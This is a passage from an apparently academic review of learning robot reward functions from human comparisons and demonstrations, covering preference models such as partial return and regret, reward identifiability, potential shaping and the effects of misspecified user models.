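A score that includes the distance to an obstacle avoids the problem without any sorting. This distance is also measured from a point, but the user wants it to be large, so the route over the laptop gets the worst score. Dennler and colleagues give the minimum distance to an obstacle as an example of a hand-made trajectory feature. They argue that a linear reward is a reasonable assumption because its features can be as complex as necessary. In Jain's system, a negative weight on the feature for liquids directly above electronics is enough to rank the middle route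 last.

But the feature, rather than coactive learning, makes it possible to represent this preference. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning could represent it with the same feature, and so could a reward function fitted to comparisons.

### What the earlier methods do better

Wilson's learner chooses its questions, which greatly reduced the number it needed in two of four tasks. Jain's robot always proposes the trajectory it currently ranks highest, even if it would learn more from proposing another. In the worked mug example, it proposed the wide route three times before dropping it.

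In Jain's method, users correct the robot's trajectories. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a division of labour in which the user explores and the robot exploits what it has learned. Corrections can help a robot that is stuck on bad movements, but the paper ranks correcting a trajectory as requiring more expertise from the user than comparing two. Jain's users could also re-rank trajectories, which is about as easy as comparing them. The paper also criticises Wilson's method because somebody has to know the problem well enough to choose useful starting states for the questions.

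Informative questions can also discourage users. Dennler and colleagues show that a robot that chooses questions purely for information may keep showing mediocre movements even when it has nearly learned what the user wants, so the user sees no progress. This is probably less of a problem for Wilson's method, which generates its segments by running policies that are plausible under its current estimate, so the segments should improve as the estimate does.

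Calinon's method needs only four to seven demonstrations per task, or per hand in the sugar task, and no ratings or comparisons. It calculates each movement with a formula, so it doesn't have to search through a large set of trajectories. Jain's users gave a similar number of pieces of feedback, about five per task, but they weren't experts, unlike Calinon's demonstrator.

### Has anyone tested the methods against each other?

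Jain and colleagues ran neither earlier method, so their results provide no direct evidence that their algorithm outperforms Wilson's or Calinon's.

No later study seems to have compared the three methods directly either. The closest is *Programming by Feedback*, which learns a utility function from comparisons of whole trajectories. It needed an average of two comparisons to balance the pole on a cart, while Wilson's method needed about 15. To balance the bicycle, it needed 15 and Wilson's method about 20. Akrour and colleagues attribute the improvement on the bicycle to learning a utility function over trajectories instead of a policy, which left a fifth as many parameters to estimate.

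They took Wilson's figures from the 2012 paper, however, which used a considerably different set-up. In the cart-pole task, their simulated user judged runs of up to 3,000 time steps, while Wilson's judged segments of 10 or 20. Their user compares each new run with the best one so far, so two comparisons involve three runs, or up to 9,000 steps. Fifteen of Wilson's queries involve at most 600 steps, so a person might well prefer to answer those.

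The tasks weren't identical either. Akrour's tracked only the pole's angle and speed, whereas Wilson's also penalised the cart for drifting from the centre. So the comparison gives some support to learning a utility function, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

The same paper reports that, surprisingly, a robot that expects users to make mistakes can get worse feedback if it expects too many. In a simulated grid world, the researchers varied both how reliable the user was and how reliable the robot assumed them to be. When the robot underestimated the user, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor trajectories. These were hard to tell apart, so the user made more mistakes.

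### Studies with real people

Studies that compare kinds of feedback are more common than tests of the three original methods, but most measure only part of what matters.

Jain and colleagues found that users re-ranked more often than they moved the arm by hand, and suggest that re-ranking is therefore easier. But users moved the arm more on harder tasks, so they may have chosen whichever method suited the task.

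*Asking Smarter Questions* gives more direct workload figures, which show that answering comparison questions takes much less physical effort than guiding an arm. With physical demand left out, the average workload was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers compared only workload between the two groups, so the figures don't show which kind of feedback produced the better reward.

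*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared what robots learned from two training methods. Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, trained a robot using both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and a method that combined demonstrations with comparisons. The researchers chose the amounts of feedback so that both methods would recover a simulated user's reward about equally well, which made it more likely that any difference would come from how real people give feedback. They conclude that learning from comparisons may work better when features are poorly designed or training has too little variety.

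The test was somewhat unfavourable to demonstrations, because people had to steer the arm with a keyboard, which is probably harder than guiding it by hand. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* also casts some doubt on the conclusion about features, because its later simulation shows that comparisons don't protect a robot from every mistake in its features. In the simulation, 500 simulated users each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons to the same kind of combined learner. When the robot lacked one of the three relevant features, it got worse with more comparisons, because it fitted the answers using only the two features it had. With all three features, it did at least as well as the paper's own method.

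How people make comparisons matters too. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had expert users compare behaviours in pairs with one tool and in groups with another, for 21 minutes each. Comparing groups produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, but users found pairs easier. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still produce the better policy in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time, so the evidence for groups is modest.

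Comparisons can also take too long. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and gave feedback through a questionnaire, a free description of their preferences, and comparisons. The questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and the description, spoken or written, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full set of comparisons covered every possible pair and would have required up to 153 answers. Participants managed about 41 in half an hour, and the researchers report severe fatigue. Choosing only the informative pairs, as Wilson and colleagues did, might have made the task much shorter.

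## What is a person judging when comparing two trajectories?

To fit a reward to comparisons, a learner has to assume something about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people tend to choose the segment with more total reward. Suppose a user compares two short clips of the robot carrying the mug. In one, the arm is speeding towards the laptop but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the arm starts on the same collision course but swerves clear, spilling a drop of coffee. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad happens in it, but most users would probably still choose the second.

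### Three models of a preference

Three models put different quantities into the same Bradley–Terry formula. Let V*(s) be the expected return from acting optimally from state s. As before, Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

The partial-return model uses the reward collected within the segment:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how much expected return the agent's actions gave up compared with optimal behaviour:

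Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

Optimal actions add nothing to regret and all others increase it, so people should prefer the segment with less.

The change in expected return compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start).

Suppose a robot starts 5 steps from a goal and every step has a reward of -1, so V* is minus the distance to the goal. Of two 2-step segments, one ends 3 steps from the goal and the other, which goes the wrong way, ends 7 steps away.

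| Model | Ends 3 steps away | Ends 7 steps away | Chance of choosing the closer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 | 98% |

Regret and change in expected return agree here because nothing is random, so Q*(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V* of the next state. Summing regret over the trajectory cancels the intermediate values of V*, so the total equals the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

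The regret model and the change-in-expected-return model make different predictions when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in 1,000 of winning 100. Buying it has an expected return of −0.9, compared with 0 for walking past the shop, so the regret is 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. The regret model therefore predicts that 71% of people would prefer a clip of someone walking past the shop to a clip of someone buying a winning ticket. The change in expected return for the winning ticket is 99, so the model based on that change predicts that practically everyone would prefer the win, as does the partial return model.

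Regret and change in expected return both take the starting state into account, so in the clips with the mug, the robot gets credit for escaping from a bad position. This partly answers Wirth and colleagues' worry about comparing segments with different starts.

In a task without randomness, all three models make the same predictions for trajectories that start in the same state and run until the task ends. The choice of model therefore matters little for Jain's complete mug trajectories but a lot for Christiano's clips of one or two seconds. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid the problem by having simulated users compare only full trajectories. But one of their tasks lasts 5,760 time steps, and one comparison of such long trajectories gives little information about which steps were good.

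### The delivery game

To test partial return against regret, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

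People considered more than the reward within each segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

The researchers used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each model predicted people's answers. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither model came close to explaining them all. One reason may be that the researchers deliberately designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, so this game was a fairly demanding test of it.

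Knox and colleagues then used each model to fit a reward to the answers and planned with that reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the partial return model. Without those answers, the rewards learned with that model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

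In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of simulated robot movement with each segment's return displayed above it. For some kinds of pairs, most of them chose the segment with the lower return. The paper's explanation is that a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. This is a little evidence against the idea that people judge by partial return under the task's official reward, but it doesn't favour regret, since the volunteers may have cared about something that the official reward leaves out.

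### Regret and distance from a target policy

Like Wilson's model of the expert, the regret model assumes that the user knows what good behaviour looks like and prefers the segment that departs from it less. Wilson and colleagues measure the departure by how different the states and actions are, while the regret model uses the resulting loss of return.

The regret model and Wilson's model can predict opposite preferences, as the mug routes show. Suppose the user's penalties are *a* = 0.1 per centimetre and *b* = 1.2 per time step near the laptop. The returns are then −10.8 for the straight route, −9.0 for the near route and −9.8 for the wide one. The near route is best, so the straight route has a regret of 1.8 and the wide route 0.8. The regret model predicts that the user will choose the wide route over the straight one 73% of the time. In the earlier example of Wilson's method, the straight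 route was at distance 1 from the near route and the wide route was at distance 2. With the near route as the target and σ = 1, Wilson's model predicts that the user will choose the straight route over the wide one 84% of the time.

Regret can also rank the route over the laptop below the routes on either side, which a distance from a target policy cannot do. Both side routes have zero regret if they are equally good, while the route over the laptop has high regret.

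Wilson's model can directly represent a user who has a slightly jerky movement in mind, whereas the regret model can represent that user only through a reward under which the movement is best.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner doesn't recover the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

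A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is regret for a single step with the sign reversed. Both models add up some number over the steps of each segment, and the fitting procedure finds whichever numbers explain the answers.

In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the robot uses one step to move away and another to return.

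This confusion does little harm if the learner gets the advantage function exactly right. The best action in every state then has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible return is also 0, and the robot achieves it by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. The robot also learns faster, because it finds out immediately whether a step was a mistake. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on the same argument when it uses a partial-return fit to recover the best policy from regret-based answers.

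Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal whether the learner has added a constant to the reward for every step. Suppose it has added 1.5, so that a step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns -0.5. The predictions for the two segments in the example don't change, since both totals rise by 3. But a robot that plans with these rewards can walk back and forth forever, earning 1 every two steps, and never finish the task. If the constant is too low, the robot ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

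Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated training runs on small grids. They compared two methods, one that planned with the learned function as if it were a reward and one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the robot could gain reward by moving in a loop and whether the best policy ended the task.

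One remedy is to include comparisons in which trajectories continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This pushes the best value in each state towards 0, although not all the way. Another remedy is to skip planning and always take the action with the highest advantage.

Neither remedy turns the advantage function into a reward that still works when the environment changes. Suppose someone puts a box in the robot's path. The learned function still gives 0 for stepping forward, because that used to be the right move, so a robot that plans with it could push against the box forever without penalty. The true reward gives -1 for every push, so a robot that plans with it would look for a way around the box.

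The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers have commonly fitted a reward function to comparisons of single replies and then trained the model to maximise it one reply at a time, ignoring how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this would be justified if the fitted function were an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for what comes later.

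### The case for keeping partial return

Partial return is much easier to compute than regret. The learner only has to add up the features in each segment and does not need to know the transitions. With regret, every adjustment to the reward weights can change the optimal behaviour, so in principle the learner has to solve a new planning problem each time.

Knox and colleagues (2022) approximate V*(s) using a set of policies. Before learning starts, they calculate the feature totals ψ(s) that each policy collects on average from each state. For any weights w, their approximation of V*(s) is then the highest value of w · ψ(s) among those policies. This is quick, but it requires the reward to be linear in known features and the set to include a good policy for whatever reward the user has.

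Researchers also have years of experience with partial return, and the analysis of advantage functions helps explain why it has worked so well. Assuming partial return may be enough to learn a good policy for one fixed task, provided the learner handles the added constant. The assumption is harder to defend when a robot needs to reuse the learned reward at a new table.

### Can training make people fit the model?

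In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an agent on people's comparisons.) They tried to change which quantity people judged by, not what people wanted. Most of the experiments used the delivery game.

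In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret. In another, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of these quantities, gave them practice comparisons with feedback, and then asked them which path scored higher on it. In a third, they taught participants in the delivery game and tested them in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The smallest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly.

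| Intervention | People per group | Model | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
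| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Regret also predicted more answers than partial return did in all four control groups. This supports the 2022 result, although the two studies share several authors and mostly used the same game.

Showing people each segment's regret or partial return had a large effect, but it isn't practical, because calculating either one requires already having the reward. Training is more realistic, but practice with feedback requires a task whose reward the teacher knows, so the test with the new game is closest to real use. In that test, training people to use partial return worked and training them to use regret didn't. The participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already tended to use regret.

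The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers. In most experiments, the interventions led to near-optimal driving more often, but training people to use partial return in the delivery game made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to the missing constant, because few of the segments in that experiment reached the end of the task. The results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons with segments that did.

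Another experiment changed the question people were asked, using a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In the control group, change in expected return predicted 67.8% of answers and regret predicted 65.9%, which is too close to favour either model. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, raised that model's figure only to 69.4%. Measured by the likelihood of the answers, the question instead moved people significantly towards judging by regret.

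These results come from small groups. The significance tests for the training experiments treated hundreds of answers as independent, although they came from only ten people per group. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment that changed the question.

Training can make people's answers more consistent with a model, but it is at best a partial solution, because people trained to use partial return didn't fully accept the rule. Asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained to use regret. Using partial return to judge a robot carrying coffee would mean ignoring where the mug is heading, which is a strange thing to ask of someone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a more promising suggestion, which is to collect judgements of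 both outcomes and decisions. A system could then learn from the first kind that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### What the user expects to happen next

Regret and change in expected return both assume that the user correctly predicts what optimal behaviour would achieve, but users can be wrong. Suppose the user in the earlier example believes that there is a shortcut to the goal behind the robot, and so prefers the segment that ends 7 steps away. If the learner's model of the room correctly contains no shortcut, and the learner assumes that the user believes the same, it will infer that the user likes that end of the room.

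Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return,

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end),

where V is the user's own estimate of future reward, right or wrong. The learner fits r and V together. In the example, it can keep the cost of 1 per step and attribute the odd choice to an overly optimistic V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted reward ranks complete futures as the user would, provided that the user judges each segment by the future they imagine following it and doesn't expect the segment to affect that future permanently. The method also works if people actually judge by partial return. The price is a second unknown function, and the tests used simulated choices, so it isn't clear how many answers a real person would have to give.

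People may also doubt that the robot will behave optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the user imagines the agent will follow. A user who thinks the robot's arm is shaky would then prefer that it stay far from the laptop, even if a steady arm could safely pass close by. A learner that assumes the user expects a steady arm would overestimate how much the user dislikes the arm being near the laptop.

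One experiment tested this idea with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal manoeuvres, one faster and one more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious manoeuvre than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

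Participants' written comments about the car's skills were more critical after the crash video. This suggests that their view of the car changed, but the video may also have made them more nervous about driving in general.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent near a cliff that made random moves a fixed share of the time, with a rater who might misjudge that share. Accurate raters produced the best results at three of the four noise levels. The most harmful error was underestimating a perfect agent, whose average return fell from 7.9 to 1.7 when the rater expected 30% of its moves to be random.

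Two papers from 2026 also start from the idea that people imagine how a segment will continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies this idea to language models' unfinished reasoning, where a preference may reverse if the evaluator expects the rest to go badly. Assmus and colleagues assume only that evaluators understand how the policy they are shown would continue, which is less demanding than knowing the optimal policy.

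Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of the agent's current behavior before asking for comparisons, and showing new examples as the agent improves. If a company showed only its robot's best runs, people could become more willing to approve risky movements, and the robot would then learn from preferences based on a false impression of its skill.

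## How much of the reward can feedback pin down, and what if the user model is wrong?

Even unlimited feedback from a user whom the robot models perfectly doesn't always determine the reward. A reward that is zero everywhere fits any optimal demonstration, and doubling a reward doesn't change any rankings. Potential shaping can change a reward much more drastically without changing which policies are optimal.

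### Potential shaping

To shape a reward, choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to imperfect users and to comparisons.

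With γ = 1, the robot gains Φ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The potentials along the way cancel, so shaping changes a trajectory's return only by Φ(end) − Φ(start).

Suppose the mug crosses the table in two steps, passing through either a point near the laptop or a point further out. The steps have rewards of −1 and −2 on the near route, and −2 and −2 on the wide one. Shaping this reward with a potential of 3 at the near point and 0 everywhere else changes the near route's rewards to 2 and −5 and leaves the wide route's rewards unchanged. The table shows how often a Boltzmann user with β = 1 would choose the near option.

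| Comparison | True returns (near, wide) | Shaped returns (near, wide) | Near chosen, true reward | Near chosen, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete routes | −3, −4 | −3, −4 | 73% | 73% |
| First steps only | −1, −2 | 2, −2 | 73% | 98% |

The complete routes share a start and an end, so comparing them can never reveal the shaping. The first steps end in different places, so the two rewards predict different answers when the user compares those steps.

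However, comparing the first steps only helps if the user judges by the reward within each segment. Shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), so regret, the difference between them, doesn't change. A user who judges by regret would choose the near first step 73% of the time under either reward. Since regret predicted people's answers better than partial return in the delivery game, comparisons of short clips may reveal less about the reward than the usual model implies.

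Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only the reward weights that affect the difference between the options, so comparing two level routes cannot identify the weight on tilt.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions a learner can't tell apart even with infinite data, a correct user model and a known β. The table leaves out transitions that can never happen, whose rewards don't matter.

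| Feedback | Rewards that remain indistinguishable |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any two with the same optimal actions |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann user | Those that differ by shaping, or by how an action's average reward is split among its possible outcomes |
| A Boltzmann user's comparisons of complete trajectories | Those that differ by shaping, if the potential is the same in every starting state |
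| A Boltzmann user's comparisons of segments of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Those that differ by a positive factor, and in some MDPs any two that rank single moves alike and agree on which are worth zero |

If segments can have any length, comparisons can determine the whole reward, because the user can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. If the user prefers the step 73% of the time and β is 1, its reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In practice, nobody asks users to compare a step with an empty segment. Comparisons between clips of equal length leave at least an additive constant in the reward undetermined, as in the example of the robot that walked back and forth for reward.

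As with demonstrations, a user who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. A user who answers inconsistently for another reason, such as boredom, doesn't provide the same information.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the robot stays in the same environment and only needs an optimal policy, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for every kind of feedback in the table except error-free comparisons, which may not determine an optimal policy when outcomes are random. Suppose a user ranks a clean short trip above a clean detour, and a detour above a spill. Let the clean short trip be worth 0 and the detour −1, and let the short route carry a 10% risk of a spill. If a spill is worth −5, the short route averages −0.5 and is the better choice. If a spill is worth −50,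 the short route averages −5 and the robot should take the detour. The user's ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

A new environment can expose ambiguity that was harmless in the old one. Suppose that carrying the mug quickly spills coffee 10% of the time, and that the true reward is 1 for a clean trip and −9 for a spill, which averages 0. A reward of −1 for a clean trip and 9 for a spill also averages 0, so a user's behaviour would be the same under both. With a shakier arm that spills half the time, the averages are −4 and 4, and a robot with the wrong reward would carry the mug quickly to spill the coffee.

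Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, its average learned reward there can be any number, even though the reward fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on an action's outcome. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

Shaping can still cause problems when the transitions change. In a deterministic task, shaping the reward with Φ = V* turns it into the optimal advantage function. A robot that mistakes advantage for reward therefore does well until somebody puts a box in its path, because the box changes the transitions and the shaping was neutral only for the old ones.

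A linear reward with a few known features probably excludes most shaped alternatives, because a bonus for reaching one point on the table isn't a weighted sum of path length and time near the laptop. The robot then relies on the designer to have chosen the right features. Combining two kinds of feedback can also help if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But most kinds leave similar gaps within a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues see more promise in feedback from several environments.

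### One policy, three users

All these results assume that the robot knows how the user's reward leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot without this knowledge. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The robot sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

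Suppose the user always takes the near route. Let R be 1 for the action the user takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

| Planner | Reward | What the robot should do for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R | Take the near route |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R | Avoid the near route |
| Indifferent: takes the near route whatever the reward | 0 | Anything |

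All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every state, so watching the user for longer can't separate them. Unlike the ambiguity from reward shaping, this one remains even if the robot watches the user in many different environments. Whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the user's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, which makes them nearly as simple as possible. A sensible explanation would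 also have to describe the user's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They prove that the three explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. But the conclusion hardly depends on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, reversing both its planner and its reward would give an explanation of almost the same length in which the user wants the opposite.

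Comparisons have the same problem. In the Boltzmann model, the answers depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a user with β = 1 and reward R answers exactly like a user with β = −1 and reward −R. Every method that fits a reward to comparisons rules out the second user by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise, which no amount of behaviour can confirm, a normative assumption.

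One possible reply is to use another measure of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three explanations in the table. But an explanation that uses the indifferent one in half of the states and the rational one in the other half could still meet that requirement.

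A better reply is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. If so, a robot could in principle use the same assumptions, but somebody would have to state them precisely.

The robot might also look at how the user decides. In the paper's poker example, Alice stays in the hand with very strong cards against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but her choice fits both. Reading the algorithm in her head would settle the question only for someone who already knew what its parts represented.

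This is a strong argument against inferring a reward without any assumptions about the user. The methods for robot arms all make such assumptions, so the practical question is how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

### How errors in the user model affect the reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in each common user model a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none, but one that assumes a Boltzmann user still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real user takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other.

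A learner can identify the user's best policy and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose the user prefers the near route, then the wide one, then the straight one, but takes the near route 60% of the time, the straight one 30% because they are often in a hurry, and the wide one 10%. The learner infers that the near route is best, but it ranks the straight route above the wide one. If a box then blocks the near route, the robot takes the straight route even though the user prefers the wide one. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model recovers the whole ranking of policies only if the user is a Boltzmann user, though the user's β can differ from the assumed one.

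None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, if the aim is to recover exactly the right optimal policies. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Their later work shows that it may not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in the discount factor, however small, there are rewards for which the distance reaches 0.5 or comes arbitrarily close to it. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees.)

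A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward when the delay is long. Suppose a user with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a mug delivered 200 steps later. The mug must be worth 1/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 7.5. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 infers a value of about 57, and the error grows without limit as the delay gets longer.

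Small errors in the observed behaviour can distort the inferred reward even more. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by almost 1, the maximum distance on their scale. This can happen when the user is nearly indifferent. If one route's return is higher by 0.004 and β is 1, the user takes it 50.1% of the time. A robot that observes 49.9% infers the opposite preference. This is the largest possible error on their scale, but taking the wrong route lowers the user's return by only 0.004. Such an error is serious only if the user's behaviour is so erratic that strong preferences barely show in it.

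Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is negative. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights, and the error in the user model by the KL divergence between the real and predicted choices. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a user who is as close to the model as they like in every state, but whose inferred weights have a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate weight vectors.

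The construction is artificial, because this user departs from the model only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. If the mug passed 12.37 cm from the laptop in a demonstration, the user would be unusually likely to choose exactly 12.37 cm, but not 12.38 cm.

To exclude users like this, Hong and colleagues assume that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least c > 0 in every direction as the reward weights change. They also assume that a single set of weights fits the data best. The expected squared error is then at most

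(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the user and the model,

where the average covers the states the user visits. Halving the error in the user model halves the bound.

The usefulness of this bound depends on c. Suppose a Boltzmann user chooses between two routes that differ by 1 on a single feature, and let p be the probability of choosing the better route. Then c can't be larger than the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the allowed weights. If the real user picks the better route 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.037. If the allowed weights let p reach 90%, the bound on the squared error is at least 0.8. If they let p reach 99%, the bound is at least 7.4, which is too loose to help when the true weight is about 1.4.

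The assumption is also demanding because it has to hold in every state. When the mug is far from the laptop, the user's next move may reveal nothing about how much they mind the laptop, and then the assumption fails. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. Still, they report that many natural biases satisfy it in their experiments, which used small grid worlds and a lunar lander game. In those experiments, small errors in the user model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, with either simulated biases or demonstrations from real people.

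Skalse and Abate object that the distance between weights is a poor measure. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour, while a reward and its double can be far apart but lead to the same behaviour. The criticism is fair, though their own measure doesn't distinguish faint preferences from strong ones. Their results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate show that a small error in the user model doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward for every possible user, and Hong and colleagues describe a group of users for whom it does.

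### Can a robot learn the user's biases?

A learner that knew the user's biases could account for them. In simulations on random MDPs and a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows which bias the user has with one that always assumes a Boltzmann user with β = 10. Using the wrong user model harmed reward inference far more than switching from one known bias to another. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

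In one of its grid worlds, a short-sighted user looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the user considered both rewards, so it infers that the top one can't be much better. A learner that modeled the short-sightedness would not infer this.

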